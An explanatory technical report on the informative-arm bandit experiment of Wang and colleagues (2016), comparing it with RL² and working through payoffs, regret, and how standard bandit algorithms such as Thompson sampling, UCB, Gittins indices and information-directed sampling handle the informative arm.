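# The informative-arm bandit experiment in meta-reinforcement learning

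## The two 2016 papers and the question they raise

The informative-arm bandit is a small experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. It comes from a team at DeepMind, the London artificial-intelligence laboratory. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a neural network eleven options and let it choose five times in a row. One of the ten ordinary options paid far more than the other nine. The eleventh option paid less than an untried ordinary option pays on average, but the size of its payout revealed which ordinary option paid the most. Training rewarded the network only for the total it collected. After training, the network chose the eleventh option first and the best-paying one for the remaining four choices.

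Although the system was trained only to collect reward, it began by giving some up. Wang and colleagues chose the problem because standard algorithms had struggled with similar ones, whereas humans and animals do sacrifice immediate reward for information.

### Bandits, regret and a network's memory

A bandit is a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends on the arm. Picking an arm is called pulling it. People usually picture a bandit as a row of slot machines, each with its own payout odds, which the player doesn't know at the start. An episode is a series of pulls on a single bandit. When it ends, the experimenter draws a new bandit and wipes the agent's memory.

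The two 2016 papers use the word "trial" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for a single pull. In the second paper, *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) use it for the whole run on one task, which this report calls an episode. In their bandit results, an "episode" is exactly one pull.

What makes a bandit hard is that each pull does two jobs. It earns something, and it tells the agent something about the arm. An agent that has found a decent arm can keep pulling it (exploiting) or try an arm it knows less about (exploring), and with a limited number of pulls, time spent on one comes out of the other. The standard way to keep score is regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Over T pulls it is

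$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t} \right)$$

where μ* is the expected reward of the best arm and μ with the subscript a_t is the expected reward of the arm the agent pulled at step t. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and another pays 0.5, every pull of the other adds 0.3 to the regret, whatever it happened to pay that time.

If the agent knows how likely each kind of bandit is, it can in principle follow the Bayes-optimal strategy. After each pull, it updates the probability of each kind of bandit, then chooses the next pull to maximize expected reward over the whole episode, taking into account what it will learn from that pull. Binz and Schulz (2022) explain in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* that this computation is intractable except in a few special cases. This is why researchers have designed many rules for bandits by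 hand, and also why they have considered having a network learn a strategy from examples.

Such a network needs a memory, since the right third pull depends on the rewards from the first two. A plain feedforward network retains nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input. The weights, the parameters that training adjusts, determine how it computes this. The method depends on the distinction between changes in the weights and changes in the hidden state. The weights change slowly, over thousands of episodes, while the hidden state can change at every pull, even with the weights frozen.

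### Meta-reinforcement learning, step by step

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) means training an agent by reinforcement learning on many related tasks so that it adapts within each new task through its memory, with its weights fixed. For bandits the procedure runs like this:

1. Draw a bandit at random from a fixed distribution of bandits.
2. Reset the hidden state, so that nothing carries over from the previous bandit.
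3. Give the network its last action and the reward that followed. The network updates its hidden state and puts out a probability for each arm. Sample an arm from those probabilities and pull it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the episode ends.
5. With an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjust the weights so that the total reward per episode goes up.
6. Go back to step 1, many thousands of times.
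7. Freeze the weights and test the agent on new bandits.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, h for the hidden state, a for the action and r for the reward:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over the distribution of bandits. In practice, later rewards are discounted somewhat. In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 episodes and then tested on 300 new ones with the learning rate set to zero, so any improvement an agent shows within a test episode has to come from the hidden state.

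Researchers often speak of two loops. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight training the outer loop and the adaptation within a task the inner loop. The outer loop is a familiar algorithm written by people. It produces the inner loop, which is whatever the trained network does with its history of actions and rewards, and which can look quite unlike the outer loop's algorithm.

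Exploration can emerge even though the procedure never mentions it, because the objective is the total reward for the episode. A poor first pull that leads to four excellent ones scores well, and training can strengthen the tendency to make it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for longer tasks, where an agent may do worse on early attempts if what it learns there raises the total later. The objective favours such behaviour when it raises the total, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

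The only unusual part of the procedure is in the third step, where the network receives the reward as an input. In standard reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm receives the reward. Without the reward input, the network could not distinguish a good arm from a bad one once its weights stopped changing. When Wang and colleagues withheld this input in their two-armed bandits, performance fell to chance. A similar idea appeared earlier in supervised learning. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related problems, and at each step supplied the correct answer to the previous one. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward.

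### What each paper tested

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* presents seven experiments, six by Wang and colleagues and one from a navigation paper by Mirowski and colleagues. Four use bandits. The first has two independent arms. In the second, if one arm gives a reward with probability p, the other gives one with probability 1 − p, so pulling either arm provides evidence about both. The third has the informative arm. In the fourth, the reward probabilities drift during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The other three experiments are a two-stage decision task from neuroscience, a visual version of Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments on how monkeys learn the rule behind a series of choices, and the maze task from Mirowski and colleagues, in which the goal moves between episodes.

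The most important change here is between the second experiment and the third. With the second experiment's mirrored arms, an agent can use the link between them while always pulling the arm that looks best so far, because each pull gives information about both arms. In the third experiment, the most useful first pull is of an arm that the agent has no reason to expect a good payout from, so a policy of always pulling the arm with the highest expected reward will not choose it.

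Duan and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, used different bandits, with 5, 10 or 50 arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives nothing. They also tested small random decision problems with ten states and five actions, where each action brings a reward and moves the agent to another state. A third task was to navigate randomly generated mazes using camera images.

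The RL² paper has no informative arm. The arms in its bandits are independent, so pulling one gives no information about any other. The mazes come a little closer. The agent had two attempts at each maze, and in the small mazes it took an average of 52 steps to reach the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it carried some information over. But finding the target also earns the agent its reward on the first attempt, so it would search the same way even if there were no second attempt. The maze result is therefore little evidence about whether an agent would give up reward to gain information.

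The confusion is understandable, because both papers came out in November 2016 and their methods are nearly the same. Duan and colleagues named theirs RL² because it treats learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a reinforcement-learning problem. Wang and colleagues called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. The shorter name became the usual one for both. Beck and colleagues write that the two teams "propose a method called RL²", and Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, also cite both papers for it. But Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, credit RL² to Duan and colleagues alone. Using one name for the method does little harm, though the teams used different training algorithms, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The shared name is misleading about the experiments, because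 a reader who learns of the informative-arm result under the name RL² will not find it in the paper of that title.

Wang and colleagues wrote that they were interested in tasks with regularities that an agent can learn to exploit, whereas Duan and colleagues had concentrated on relatively unstructured tasks, such as bandits with uniformly random arms. An arm whose payout always identifies the best arm is about as strong a regularity as a bandit can have.

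### How RL² did on ordinary bandits

The bandit results of Duan and colleagues are still useful as history because they show where this kind of training worked and where it began to struggle. The team compared the trained network with several hand-designed algorithms over 10, 100 and 500 pulls. The most demanding comparison was with the Gittins index, which scores each arm separately and pulls the one with the highest score. When the arms are independent, this strategy is optimal for an endless run of pulls in which later rewards count for steadily less. Over a short, fixed run, it can do worse than a method that stops exploring sooner.

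With 10 pulls, the network matched or slightly beat every other method. With 100 pulls, it had the highest average for 5 arms (78.7 against 78.3 for the Gittins index) and 10 arms (83.5 against 82.8), and it came within half a point of Gittins for 50 arms. With 500 pulls, it fell behind Gittins by about one per cent for 5 and 10 arms. The gap was larger for 50 arms, where the network averaged 438.9 and Gittins 463.7. Random pulling earns about 250 in that setting, so the network's gain over random was a little under nine tenths of the gain Gittins achieved.

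Duan and colleagues tested whether the network was too small or training had failed to find a strategy that the network could carry out. They trained the same architecture to imitate recorded play based on the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the Gittins index itself. The network could therefore carry out the strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

Later results in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) mostly support this. The paper introduced a different architecture and trained it on the same bandits with the same family of training algorithm. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the new architecture earned 442.6, barely more than the recurrent network and well short of Gittins. At 1,000 pulls it earned 889.8, against 847.4 for the recurrent network and 944.1 for Gittins, so the choice of network can matter in long episodes. But the informative-arm task has five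 pulls, and the agent must remember the identity of only one arm. If a recurrent agent fails there, its training is a more likely cause than the size of its memory.

### What remains to settle

The method is still in use. Grigsby and colleagues used a variant of RL² as their meta-RL baseline in November 2026. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites both 2016 papers for the idea and applies it to a language model. The model gets several attempts at the same task and learns from a reward that also counts later attempts. Its success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by 14 on MineSweeper and by 19 on a simulated shopping site. But Norman and Clune found RL² agents that learned to avoid exploring when exploring reduced their reward, on a bandit that looks no harder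 than the one from 2016.

This raises two questions. The first is what the agent's first pull, which gives up immediate reward for information, shows about the agent. The informative arm was arm 11 in every episode, so the agent could have pulled it out of fixed habit rather than by weighing the lost reward against the value of the information. The second is how well the result has held up since 2016, and whether anyone outside the original team has trained an agent on the same task and seen the same first pull.

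## Setting up the task and pricing the information

The informative-arm experiment of Wang and colleagues uses eleven arms. Arms 1 to 10 are the ordinary arms. One of them, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. Arm 11 is the informative arm, and it pays one tenth of the target's number: 0.1 if the target is arm 1, 0.7 if it is arm 7, 1.0 if it is arm 10. With k for the number of the target, the reward for pulling arm a is

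$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 5 & a = k \\ 1 & a \le 10,\ a \neq k \\ k/10 & a = 11 \end{cases}$$

An episode lasts five pulls. Each arm's reward is fixed within an episode, so one pull reveals it. The experimenter redraws k before each episode, with all ten values equally likely, while arm 11 keeps the same role throughout.

The network receives its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. Wang and colleagues gave it the reward as a "one-hot" code to make learning easier. This is a list with a slot for each possible value, holding a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 in the others. The network therefore doesn't have to work out that 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and means something different from both. One of the task's eleven possible payouts is ambiguous, because a reward of 1 may come from an ordinary non-target arm or from arm 11 when the target is arm 10. The network needs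 the last action to tell these apart, so anyone rebuilding the task should keep that input.

### One episode, with the target at arm 2

The agent begins with a blank memory and no reason to prefer one ordinary arm to another. It pulls arm 11 and receives 0.2. Ten times 0.2 is 2, so the target is arm 2. The agent pulls arm 2 for the remaining four pulls and collects 5 each time, for a total of 20.2. A second pull of arm 11 would pay 0.2 again and reveal nothing new.

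An agent that ignored arm 11 and tried the ordinary arms in order would, by luck, have done slightly better here, earning 1 from arm 1 and then 5 from each of four pulls of arm 2, for a total of 21. A searching agent finds the target within two pulls in only one episode in five and falls well behind in the other four, so a single episode is a poor guide to which plan is better.

### What the first pull costs

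On the first pull, an ordinary arm has a 10% chance of paying 5 and a 90% chance of paying 1, for an average of 1.4. Arm 11 is equally likely to pay 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, for an average of 0.55.

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot 1 = 1.4, \qquad \tfrac{1}{10}\,(0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0) = 0.55$$

Wang and colleagues give both values. The difference, 0.85, is the expected reward that the agent gives up on its first pull by choosing arm 11 to get the information.

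Arm 11 has a low average payout, and even its highest payout, 1.0, only equals the lowest payout of an ordinary arm. In many bandits, an agent may try a poor-looking arm because it could turn out to be excellent, and a designer can build this optimism into an algorithm. Optimism can't explain pulling arm 11, which is never the best arm in any episode and is useful only for what its payout reveals about the others.

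Whether an agent gives up immediate reward by pulling arm 11 depends on the nine non-target arms paying 1 rather than 0, a detail that is easy to lose when copying the task. If they paid 0, an untried ordinary arm would be worth 0.5 on the first pull, and arm 11, at 0.55, would be the better choice even for an agent that cared only about the next reward. An earlier design has this property. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), which Wang and colleagues cite, describes a bandit with K ordinary actions, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, plus a "revealing action" that pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. The revealing action never pays more than one half, so it is never the best. But with ten ordinary actions it pays about 0.146 on average, against 0.1 for an untried ordinary action, and it keeps this advantage whenever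 there are four or more ordinary actions. The example shows, as Russo and Van Roy intended, that some algorithms never choose an action known to be suboptimal. It doesn't test whether an agent will give up expected immediate reward for information, because the revealing action already has the higher expected reward. The 2016 task does require that sacrifice.

Russo and Van Roy also define the information gain of an action as the expected drop in uncertainty about which action is best. At the start of the 2016 task, ten arms are equally likely to be the target, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Pulling arm 11 once removes all of it. Pulling an ordinary arm removes about 0.47 bits on average, because nine times out of ten it only rules out that arm. Arm 11 is about seven times as informative as any other first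 pull, but yields 0.85 less reward.

### What each plan earns over five pulls

The totals that follow are calculations from the published payoffs, not results that Wang and colleagues reported.

The informed plan pulls arm 11 once and the target four times, for an expected 0.55 + 20 = 20.55. The natural alternative is to search the ordinary arms one by one and stay on the target once it turns up. By pull t a searching agent has tried up to t of the ten arms, so it is on the target with probability t/10 and expects 1 + 0.4t from that pull. Over five pulls this comes to

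$$1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0$$

There is also a compromise, which is to gamble one pull on an ordinary arm and turn to arm 11 only if the gamble fails. It earns 25 one time in ten, and otherwise 1, then 0.55 on average, then three times 5:

$$0.1 \cdot 25 + 0.9 \cdot (1 + 0.55 + 15) \approx 17.4$$

This is the most an agent can expect if it pulls an ordinary arm first, so the informed plan is the best one. An agent that knew the target from the start would earn 25. The informed plan therefore has an expected regret of 4.45, all from the first pull, and searching has a regret of 14.

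For this experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the agent to maximize discounted reward rather than these plain totals. They used a discount factor of 0.8, so each reward counts for 0.8 times as much as it would have one pull earlier, and a reward on the fifth pull counts for about 0.41 of its face value. Discounting makes information less attractive because the agent gives up reward immediately to get it and benefits later.

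| Plan | Expected total | With discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target known from the start | 25.00 | 16.81 |
| Arm 11 first, then the target | 20.55 | 12.36 |
| One ordinary arm, then arm 11 if needed | 17.40 | 10.00 |
| Search the ordinary arms | 11.00 | 6.81 |

The order stays the same, and the informed plan still earns nearly twice as much as searching. But the advantage comes entirely from using the information in arm 11's payout. An agent that pulled arm 11, ignored the payout and then searched with its four remaining pulls would average 8.55, less than if it had never pulled arm 11. An agent early in training is in roughly that position.

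### How good the bargain is

With only one pull, choosing arm 11 is worse than searching, because it earns 0.55 on average against 1.4. With two pulls, starting with arm 11 is better, because the second pull earns 5 for certain. The last column below gives the break-even point, which is the average payout arm 11 would need for the informed plan to match searching, if its payout still identified the target.

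| Pulls per episode | Arm 11 first | Searching | Break-even average payout of arm 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.40 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.00 | −7.0 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 | −9.0 |

At the published length of five pulls, then, arm 11 would be worth pulling first at any average reward above −9. At −9, the agent would give up 1.4 + 9 = 10.4 on the first pull. In the actual task it gives up 0.85, about a twelfth as much. With the discount of 0.8, the break-even reward rises to −5 and the most worth giving up falls to 6.4, still more than seven times what the agent actually gives up.

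This limits how much the first pull can reveal about the agent's judgement. An agent would still pull arm 11 if it undervalued the information fivefold or overvalued it by any amount. The published task can establish that training found a strategy of giving up immediate reward for information. Testing whether the agent weighs that trade-off correctly requires versions of the task in which the information is sometimes not worth the lost reward.

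### Choices for anyone building a variant

The simplest change is to subtract a constant from every payout of arm 11. The agent then gives up more immediate reward for the same information, which tests whether its first pull depends on the size of that sacrifice. The right constant depends on the discount. If arm 11 paid −7 on average, the informed plan would still earn more undiscounted reward than searching (13 against 11), but training with a discount of 0.8 would favour searching, so an agent that avoided arm 11 would be doing what its training rewarded. A version in which the agent gives up no immediate reward on average is a useful control. Adding 0.85 to each payout of arm 11 achieves this by raising its average to 1.4, although some of its payouts then exceed 1.

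Norman and Clune made a similar comparison on a different bandit. One of its ten arms gives a fixed, known reward, and the average rewards of the other nine are drawn at random around zero. Trying another arm lost half a point on average when the fixed reward was 0.5, and nothing when it was 0. Over 100 pulls, their RL² agents averaged 117.9 with the fixed reward at 0 and 56.1 with it at 0.5, even though an agent that plays well can earn more in the 0.5 version. The immediate loss from exploring therefore had a large effect on what the agents learned, even though exploring was still the better plan.

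For another task, Norman and Clune set the price with a break-even calculation. Their agent moves around a dark grid of hidden treasures and traps, whose values are spread evenly between a lower limit ρ and 2, and it can come back in later rounds to any treasure it has found. Visiting an unknown object and then returning n times if it proves to be a treasure is worth

$$\frac{2+\rho}{2} + n\,\frac{2}{2-\rho}$$

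on average. At ρ = −4 the first visit costs 1 and each possible return is worth a third of a point, so exploring pays only if the agent can make more than three returns. In the 11-armed task a single pull of the target is enough to repay the first pull. A designer who wants a harder test can choose the required number of repeats first and work back to the payoffs.

Changing the number of pulls tests something closer to foresight, because the reward given up for the information stays at 0.85 and only the information's usefulness changes. Psychologists have run this test on people with the Horizon Task, developed by Wilson and colleagues and used in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*. Participants choose between two options and get either one choice or six. With one choice, nothing they learn can help them later, so the one-choice games provide a baseline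 for exploration in the longer games. The equivalent here would be to mix one-pull and five-pull episodes and tell the network which kind it is in. An agent that takes the future into account should pull an ordinary arm in a one-pull episode and start with arm 11 in a five-pull episode. The 2016 input isn't sufficient for this, since it gives the number of the current pull but not how many remain.

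Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out how episode length interacts with noise. Their bandit has two arms. One always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ that changes from episode to episode, centred on −1, so trying it usually costs something. If the agent tries it n times in an episode of T pulls and then commits to whichever arm looks better, the best n is the one that maximizes

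$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big]$$

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate after n tries. The first term is the cost of exploring, and the second is what the remaining pulls bring in if the estimate comes out positive. Noisier rewards make the estimate worse and shorter episodes leave less time to use it. Past a sharp boundary the best n drops to zero, and RL² agents trained across a grid of settings showed much the same boundary. Close to it, on the side where exploring was slightly better, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Some explored and others never tried the uncertain arm at all. Anyone who prices a variant near break-even should therefore plan for many training runs, since one or two could land on either side.

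Noise can also be added to the message. Suppose arm 11 indicates the true target with probability q and otherwise indicates one of the other nine ordinary arms at random, with the same answer throughout the episode. The best response is to try the indicated arm once and search the rest if it gives a reward of 1. This strategy earns about 7.2 + 13.3q, which is more than searching from the start earns if q is above roughly 0.28. An agent that always trusts the message and stays on the indicated arm for all four remaining pulls earns 4.55 + 16q. At q = 0.5, the agent that checks the message earns about 13.9 and the one that always trusts it earns about 12.6, so a noisy message can help distinguish between them. The original task can't do this because its message is always right.

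Moving the informative arm, arm 11, to a different position in each episode tests whether the agent has tied its first pull to a position or to the arm's function, provided that the network receives a cue showing which arm is informative. Without a cue, all eleven arms look alike on the first pull, each with an expected reward of about 1.32, so the agent can no longer choose to give up immediate reward for information. The task then becomes recognizing the informative arm after pulling it by chance.

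How the information is encoded may matter as much as how much reward the agent gives up to get it. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) kept the 2016 payoffs but gave the network the reward as a plain number instead of a one-hot code. They also allowed six pulls and used a discount of 0.95, which both make the information more valuable. Over six pulls, the informed plan earns 25.55 and searching earns 14.4. Their RL² agents learned to pull arm 11 first but did not use its payout consistently. A second type of agent, which also learned to predict upcoming rewards, mastered the task from the same plain numbers, so the information was usable in that form. Kuo and colleagues think the lack of a one-hot code made the history harder to represent. That is plausible, but they also used a different kind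 of recurrent network from the 2016 team, and only a comparison that changes just the code would settle the question.

A designer can also convey the information through an observation instead of the reward. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a task called Treasure Mountain, in which the agent can either search the grass for a treasure or take a penalty to climb a mountain and see where the treasure is. Climbing earns more on average but is harder to learn, partly because of the penalty and partly because the agent has to learn to interpret what it sees from the top and remember it on the way down.

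## Choosing the algorithms to compare with

Wang and colleagues compared their trained agent with Thompson sampling and UCB, two of the most widely used bandit algorithms, and the agent beat both. The significance of this result depends on how each algorithm treats an arm that gives a low reward but a lot of information. The task is small enough to work this out by hand. Unless a source is named, the totals and scores below are calculations from the published payoffs.

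### Thompson sampling searches and never pulls arm 11

Thompson sampling keeps a probability for every possible version of the task. Before each pull, it draws one version at random according to those probabilities, then pulls the arm that would be best in that version. Its chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability it assigns to that arm being best.

Suppose the algorithm has the true prior, meaning that it starts with the payoff rule and gives all ten targets equal probability. There are ten possible versions of the task, one for each target. If the algorithm first draws the version in which arm 7 is the target, it pulls arm 7. A reward of 1 rules that version out, and the next draw comes from the remaining nine. A reward of 5 rules out all the others, and the algorithm keeps pulling arm 7. The algorithm never pulls arm 11, because arm 11 isn't the best arm in any version.

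This is the same arm-by-arm search that earns 11.0 on average. Its total is 5 in the half of episodes where five pulls don't find the target, and between 9 and 25 in the rest. The standard deviation is about 7.2, so even an average over 300 test episodes has a standard error of about 0.4, and it is better to use the exact average than to simulate it.

Wang and colleagues also saw Thompson sampling with the true prior search the possible targets and stay on the target if it found it. In a caption, they write that neither Thompson sampling nor UCB can take advantage of the dependencies between arms. That isn't quite the problem for Thompson sampling with the true prior, which can use the information from arm 11 but never selects that arm. If an experimenter forced it to pull arm 11 first, the payout would rule out nine of the ten versions, and the algorithm would then pull the target four times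 and average 20.55.

### UCB never finishes its first sweep

UCB gives each arm an optimistic score, its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. An untried arm has an unlimited bonus, so the standard version starts by trying every arm once. With eleven arms and five pulls, it can't try them all. Wang and colleagues found that UCB did worse than Thompson sampling because it went on to the next untried arm even after finding the target.

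If the sweep runs in random order, each pull earns the average over all eleven arms:

$$\frac{5 + 9\cdot 1 + 0.55}{11} \approx 1.32$$

UCB earns about 6.6 over five pulls, exactly what an agent would average by choosing at random. It pulls arm 11 in five out of eleven episodes but gains nothing from it, because it uses a payout of 0.7 only to estimate the value of arm 11. Forcing it to start with arm 11 would lower its average to 6.15. UCB would need a twelfth pull before it could act on anything it had learned.

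The name UCB also covers a broader principle. Russo and Van Roy describe the optimistic score as the greatest average reward that is statistically plausible given the data. Applying that definition with the payoff rule built in gives a different algorithm. It searches the ordinary arms, because an untried one might yield 5 while arm 11 can yield at most 1, and it earns 11.0. The choice of version changes the score by 4.4 points, so a report of a UCB baseline on this task should say which one it used.

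### Gittins indices leave out what one arm reveals about another

The Gittins index assumes that the arms are independent. An arm's score is the highest reward per pull that the arm could offer, with later pulls discounted, to a player who may drop it at any time. For an untried ordinary arm, the best approach is to pull once and continue only if it pays 5. At a discount factor of 0.8, all the pulls after the first have a combined weight of 4, so the index is

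$$\frac{1.4 + 0.1\cdot 5\cdot 4}{1 + 0.1\cdot 4} \approx 2.43$$

The same calculation gives arm 11 an index of about 0.74. This index reflects the chance that arm 11's own payout is fairly high, but not the value of identifying the target. An ordinary arm that has paid 1 has an index of 1. The Gittins strategy therefore tries new ordinary arms until one pays 5, and also earns 11.0.

Wang and colleagues used the Gittins index, which assumes independent arms, in their first experiment, where the two arms were independent. It beat the trained agent, which beat Thompson sampling and UCB. For the informative-arm task, they discuss only Thompson sampling and UCB.

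### What a win over these algorithms establishes

No plan that ignores arm 11's payout can average more than 11.0, which is what Thompson sampling averages. An agent that clearly beats Thompson sampling must therefore be using the payout in at least some episodes. Beating standard UCB shows very little, because choosing arms at random does as well as UCB.

Adding more baselines that search the ordinary arms would only repeat the same comparison. A greedy algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward, searches those arms. So does expected improvement, a rule common in engineering optimization that favours arms whose own reward might beat the current best estimate. Both earn 11.0, the same as Thompson sampling and the Gittins index, even though all four algorithms have different justifications.

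The comparison is also uneven because the agent had been trained on many episodes with the same payoff rule, while standard UCB had no information about the rule. Thompson sampling had the rule but could not take into account what a pull would reveal about other arms. The agent's result is still real, but the fair comparison is with the best possible plan, at 20.55.

An experimenter can place an agent on a scale from 11.0 to 20.55, but should also record the individual pulls, because an agent that sometimes fails to choose the informative arm can get the same total as one that sometimes fails to use its payout. An agent that starts with arm 11 in half of its episodes and searches in the rest averages about 15.8. So does an agent that always starts with arm 11 but acts on its payout in only 60% of episodes and searches in the others.

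### A simple rule that does pull arm 11

Some hand-designed algorithms do solve the task. The knowledge gradient scores an arm by its expected reward plus the number of pulls left afterwards times the expected rise in the best available estimate. At the start, the best estimate for any arm is 1.4. Pulling arm 11 raises it to 5 for certain. Pulling an ordinary arm raises it to 1.8 on average. With four pulls left afterwards, the scores are

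$$0.55 + 4\,(5 - 1.4) = 14.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.4 + 4\,(1.8 - 1.4) = 3.0$$

The knowledge gradient pulls arm 11, then the target, and earns 20.55. Russo and Van Roy point out that this rule, unlike expected improvement, values information about other arms. They also give an example where it fails. One arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, while the other gives a reward of 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the better case has a prior probability of a quarter or less, one success doesn't raise the uncertain arm's expected reward above the known arm's. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying the uncertain arm and never does, however long the run.

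### Information-directed sampling

In Russo and Van Roy's revealing-action example, an algorithm that searches through K ordinary actions makes (K − 1)/2 failed attempts on average before it finds the rewarding one, so its average regret is 4.5 for ten actions and 49.5 for a hundred. An algorithm that uses the revealing action has a total regret of less than 1, whatever K is.

Their own proposal, information-directed sampling, makes that choice. At each step it considers every action, and every way of choosing at random among actions, and picks the option π with the smallest value of

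$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

Here Δ is the expected regret of the next pull, and g is its information gain about the best arm. A lower ratio means less regret for the information gained. Russo and Van Roy prove that choosing randomly between at most two actions is always enough to minimize the ratio.

On the 11-armed task the best arm always pays 5, so the expected regret of the first pull is 5 − 0.55 = 4.45 for arm 11 and 5 − 1.4 = 3.6 for an ordinary arm. In natural-logarithm units, arm 11's 3.32 bits of information become ln 10 ≈ 2.303, and an ordinary arm's 0.47 bits become

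$$\tfrac{1}{10}\ln 10 + \tfrac{9}{10}\ln\tfrac{10}{9} \approx 0.325$$

The two scores are then

$$\frac{4.45^2}{2.303} \approx 8.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.6^2}{0.325} \approx 39.9$$

No mixture of the two does better than 8.6, so the rule always pulls arm 11 first. Measuring information in bits would scale both scores equally and leave the choice the same. After the first pull, the target has zero expected regret, so the rule keeps pulling it.

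The ratio may look arbitrary, but Russo and Van Roy derive a guarantee from it. Over T pulls, expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\overline{\Psi}\; H\; T}$$

where Ψ with a bar is the average ratio over the run and H is the initial uncertainty about the best arm. Here the ratio is 8.6 on the first pull and 0 on the other four, which averages 1.72. With H = 2.303 and T = 5, the bound comes to 4.45, exactly the regret of the informed plan. For the arm-by-arm search the bound is about 17.5, against an actual regret of 14.

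| Algorithm | First pull | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan, knowledge gradient, information-directed sampling | Arm 11 | 20.55 |
| Thompson sampling with the true prior, Gittins index, greedy choice, UCB with the payoff rule | An ordinary arm | 11.0 |
| Standard UCB in random order, random choice | Any arm | 6.6 |

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) found the same split on the revealing-action example when language models carried out the algorithms.

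### Where the successful rules disagree

Three methods share the top row of the table, so the published task can't distinguish between them. Variants can. Information-directed sampling takes no account of how many pulls remain, because Russo and Van Roy designed it for long runs, where the number hardly matters. In a one-pull episode it would still pull arm 11, although the information would be useless. Lowering arm 11's payouts by a constant separates the methods further:

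| Method | One pull, published payoffs | Five pulls, arm 11 averages −4 | Five pulls, arm 11 averages −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | Ordinary arm | Arm 11 | Ordinary arm |
| Knowledge gradient | Ordinary arm | Arm 11 | Arm 11 |
| Information-directed sampling | Arm 11 | Arm 11 about one time in three | Ordinary arm |
| Thompson sampling | Ordinary arm | Ordinary arm | Ordinary arm |

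The table uses undiscounted rewards. At an average of −10, the knowledge gradient gives up too much because it counts only what the next pull teaches, which undervalues a search that would continue to make progress. At −4, information-directed sampling is too conservative. Neither rule replaces the best possible plan, which a short program can compute exactly by working backwards from the last pull, but both are useful as alternative descriptions of a trained agent. If the agent's first pulls match the best plan's across several variants, that is much stronger evidence of good judgement than one high total on the original task.

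### An agent built to seek information

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, tested neural-network agents on a closely related task. Their "informative bandit" has N arms, exactly one of which gives a reward. An additional action never gives a reward, but the observation that follows it shows which arm does. If the reward is 1, an untried arm gives 1/N on average, so the agent gives up some expected reward for the information, but very little when there are many arms.

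Lu and colleagues compared three agents that learned from their observations in the same way and differed only in how they chose actions. The first used Thompson sampling and never chose the revealing action. The second used a form of information-directed sampling that sought information about the rewards of actions. It didn't choose the revealing action either, because that action's reward is always zero, so the agent's formula assigned it no information value. Only the third agent, which sought information about the whole observation, chose the revealing action.

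They plotted learning time against the number of arms, with a line showing where the two are equal. They repeated the comparison on a chain of states, where the agent had to take several steps to reach the revealing observation, and reported the same pattern. There, the third agent learned the best policy in a nearly constant number of episodes, however many states the chain had. An agent that has to test the possibilities one at a time takes longer as their number grows.

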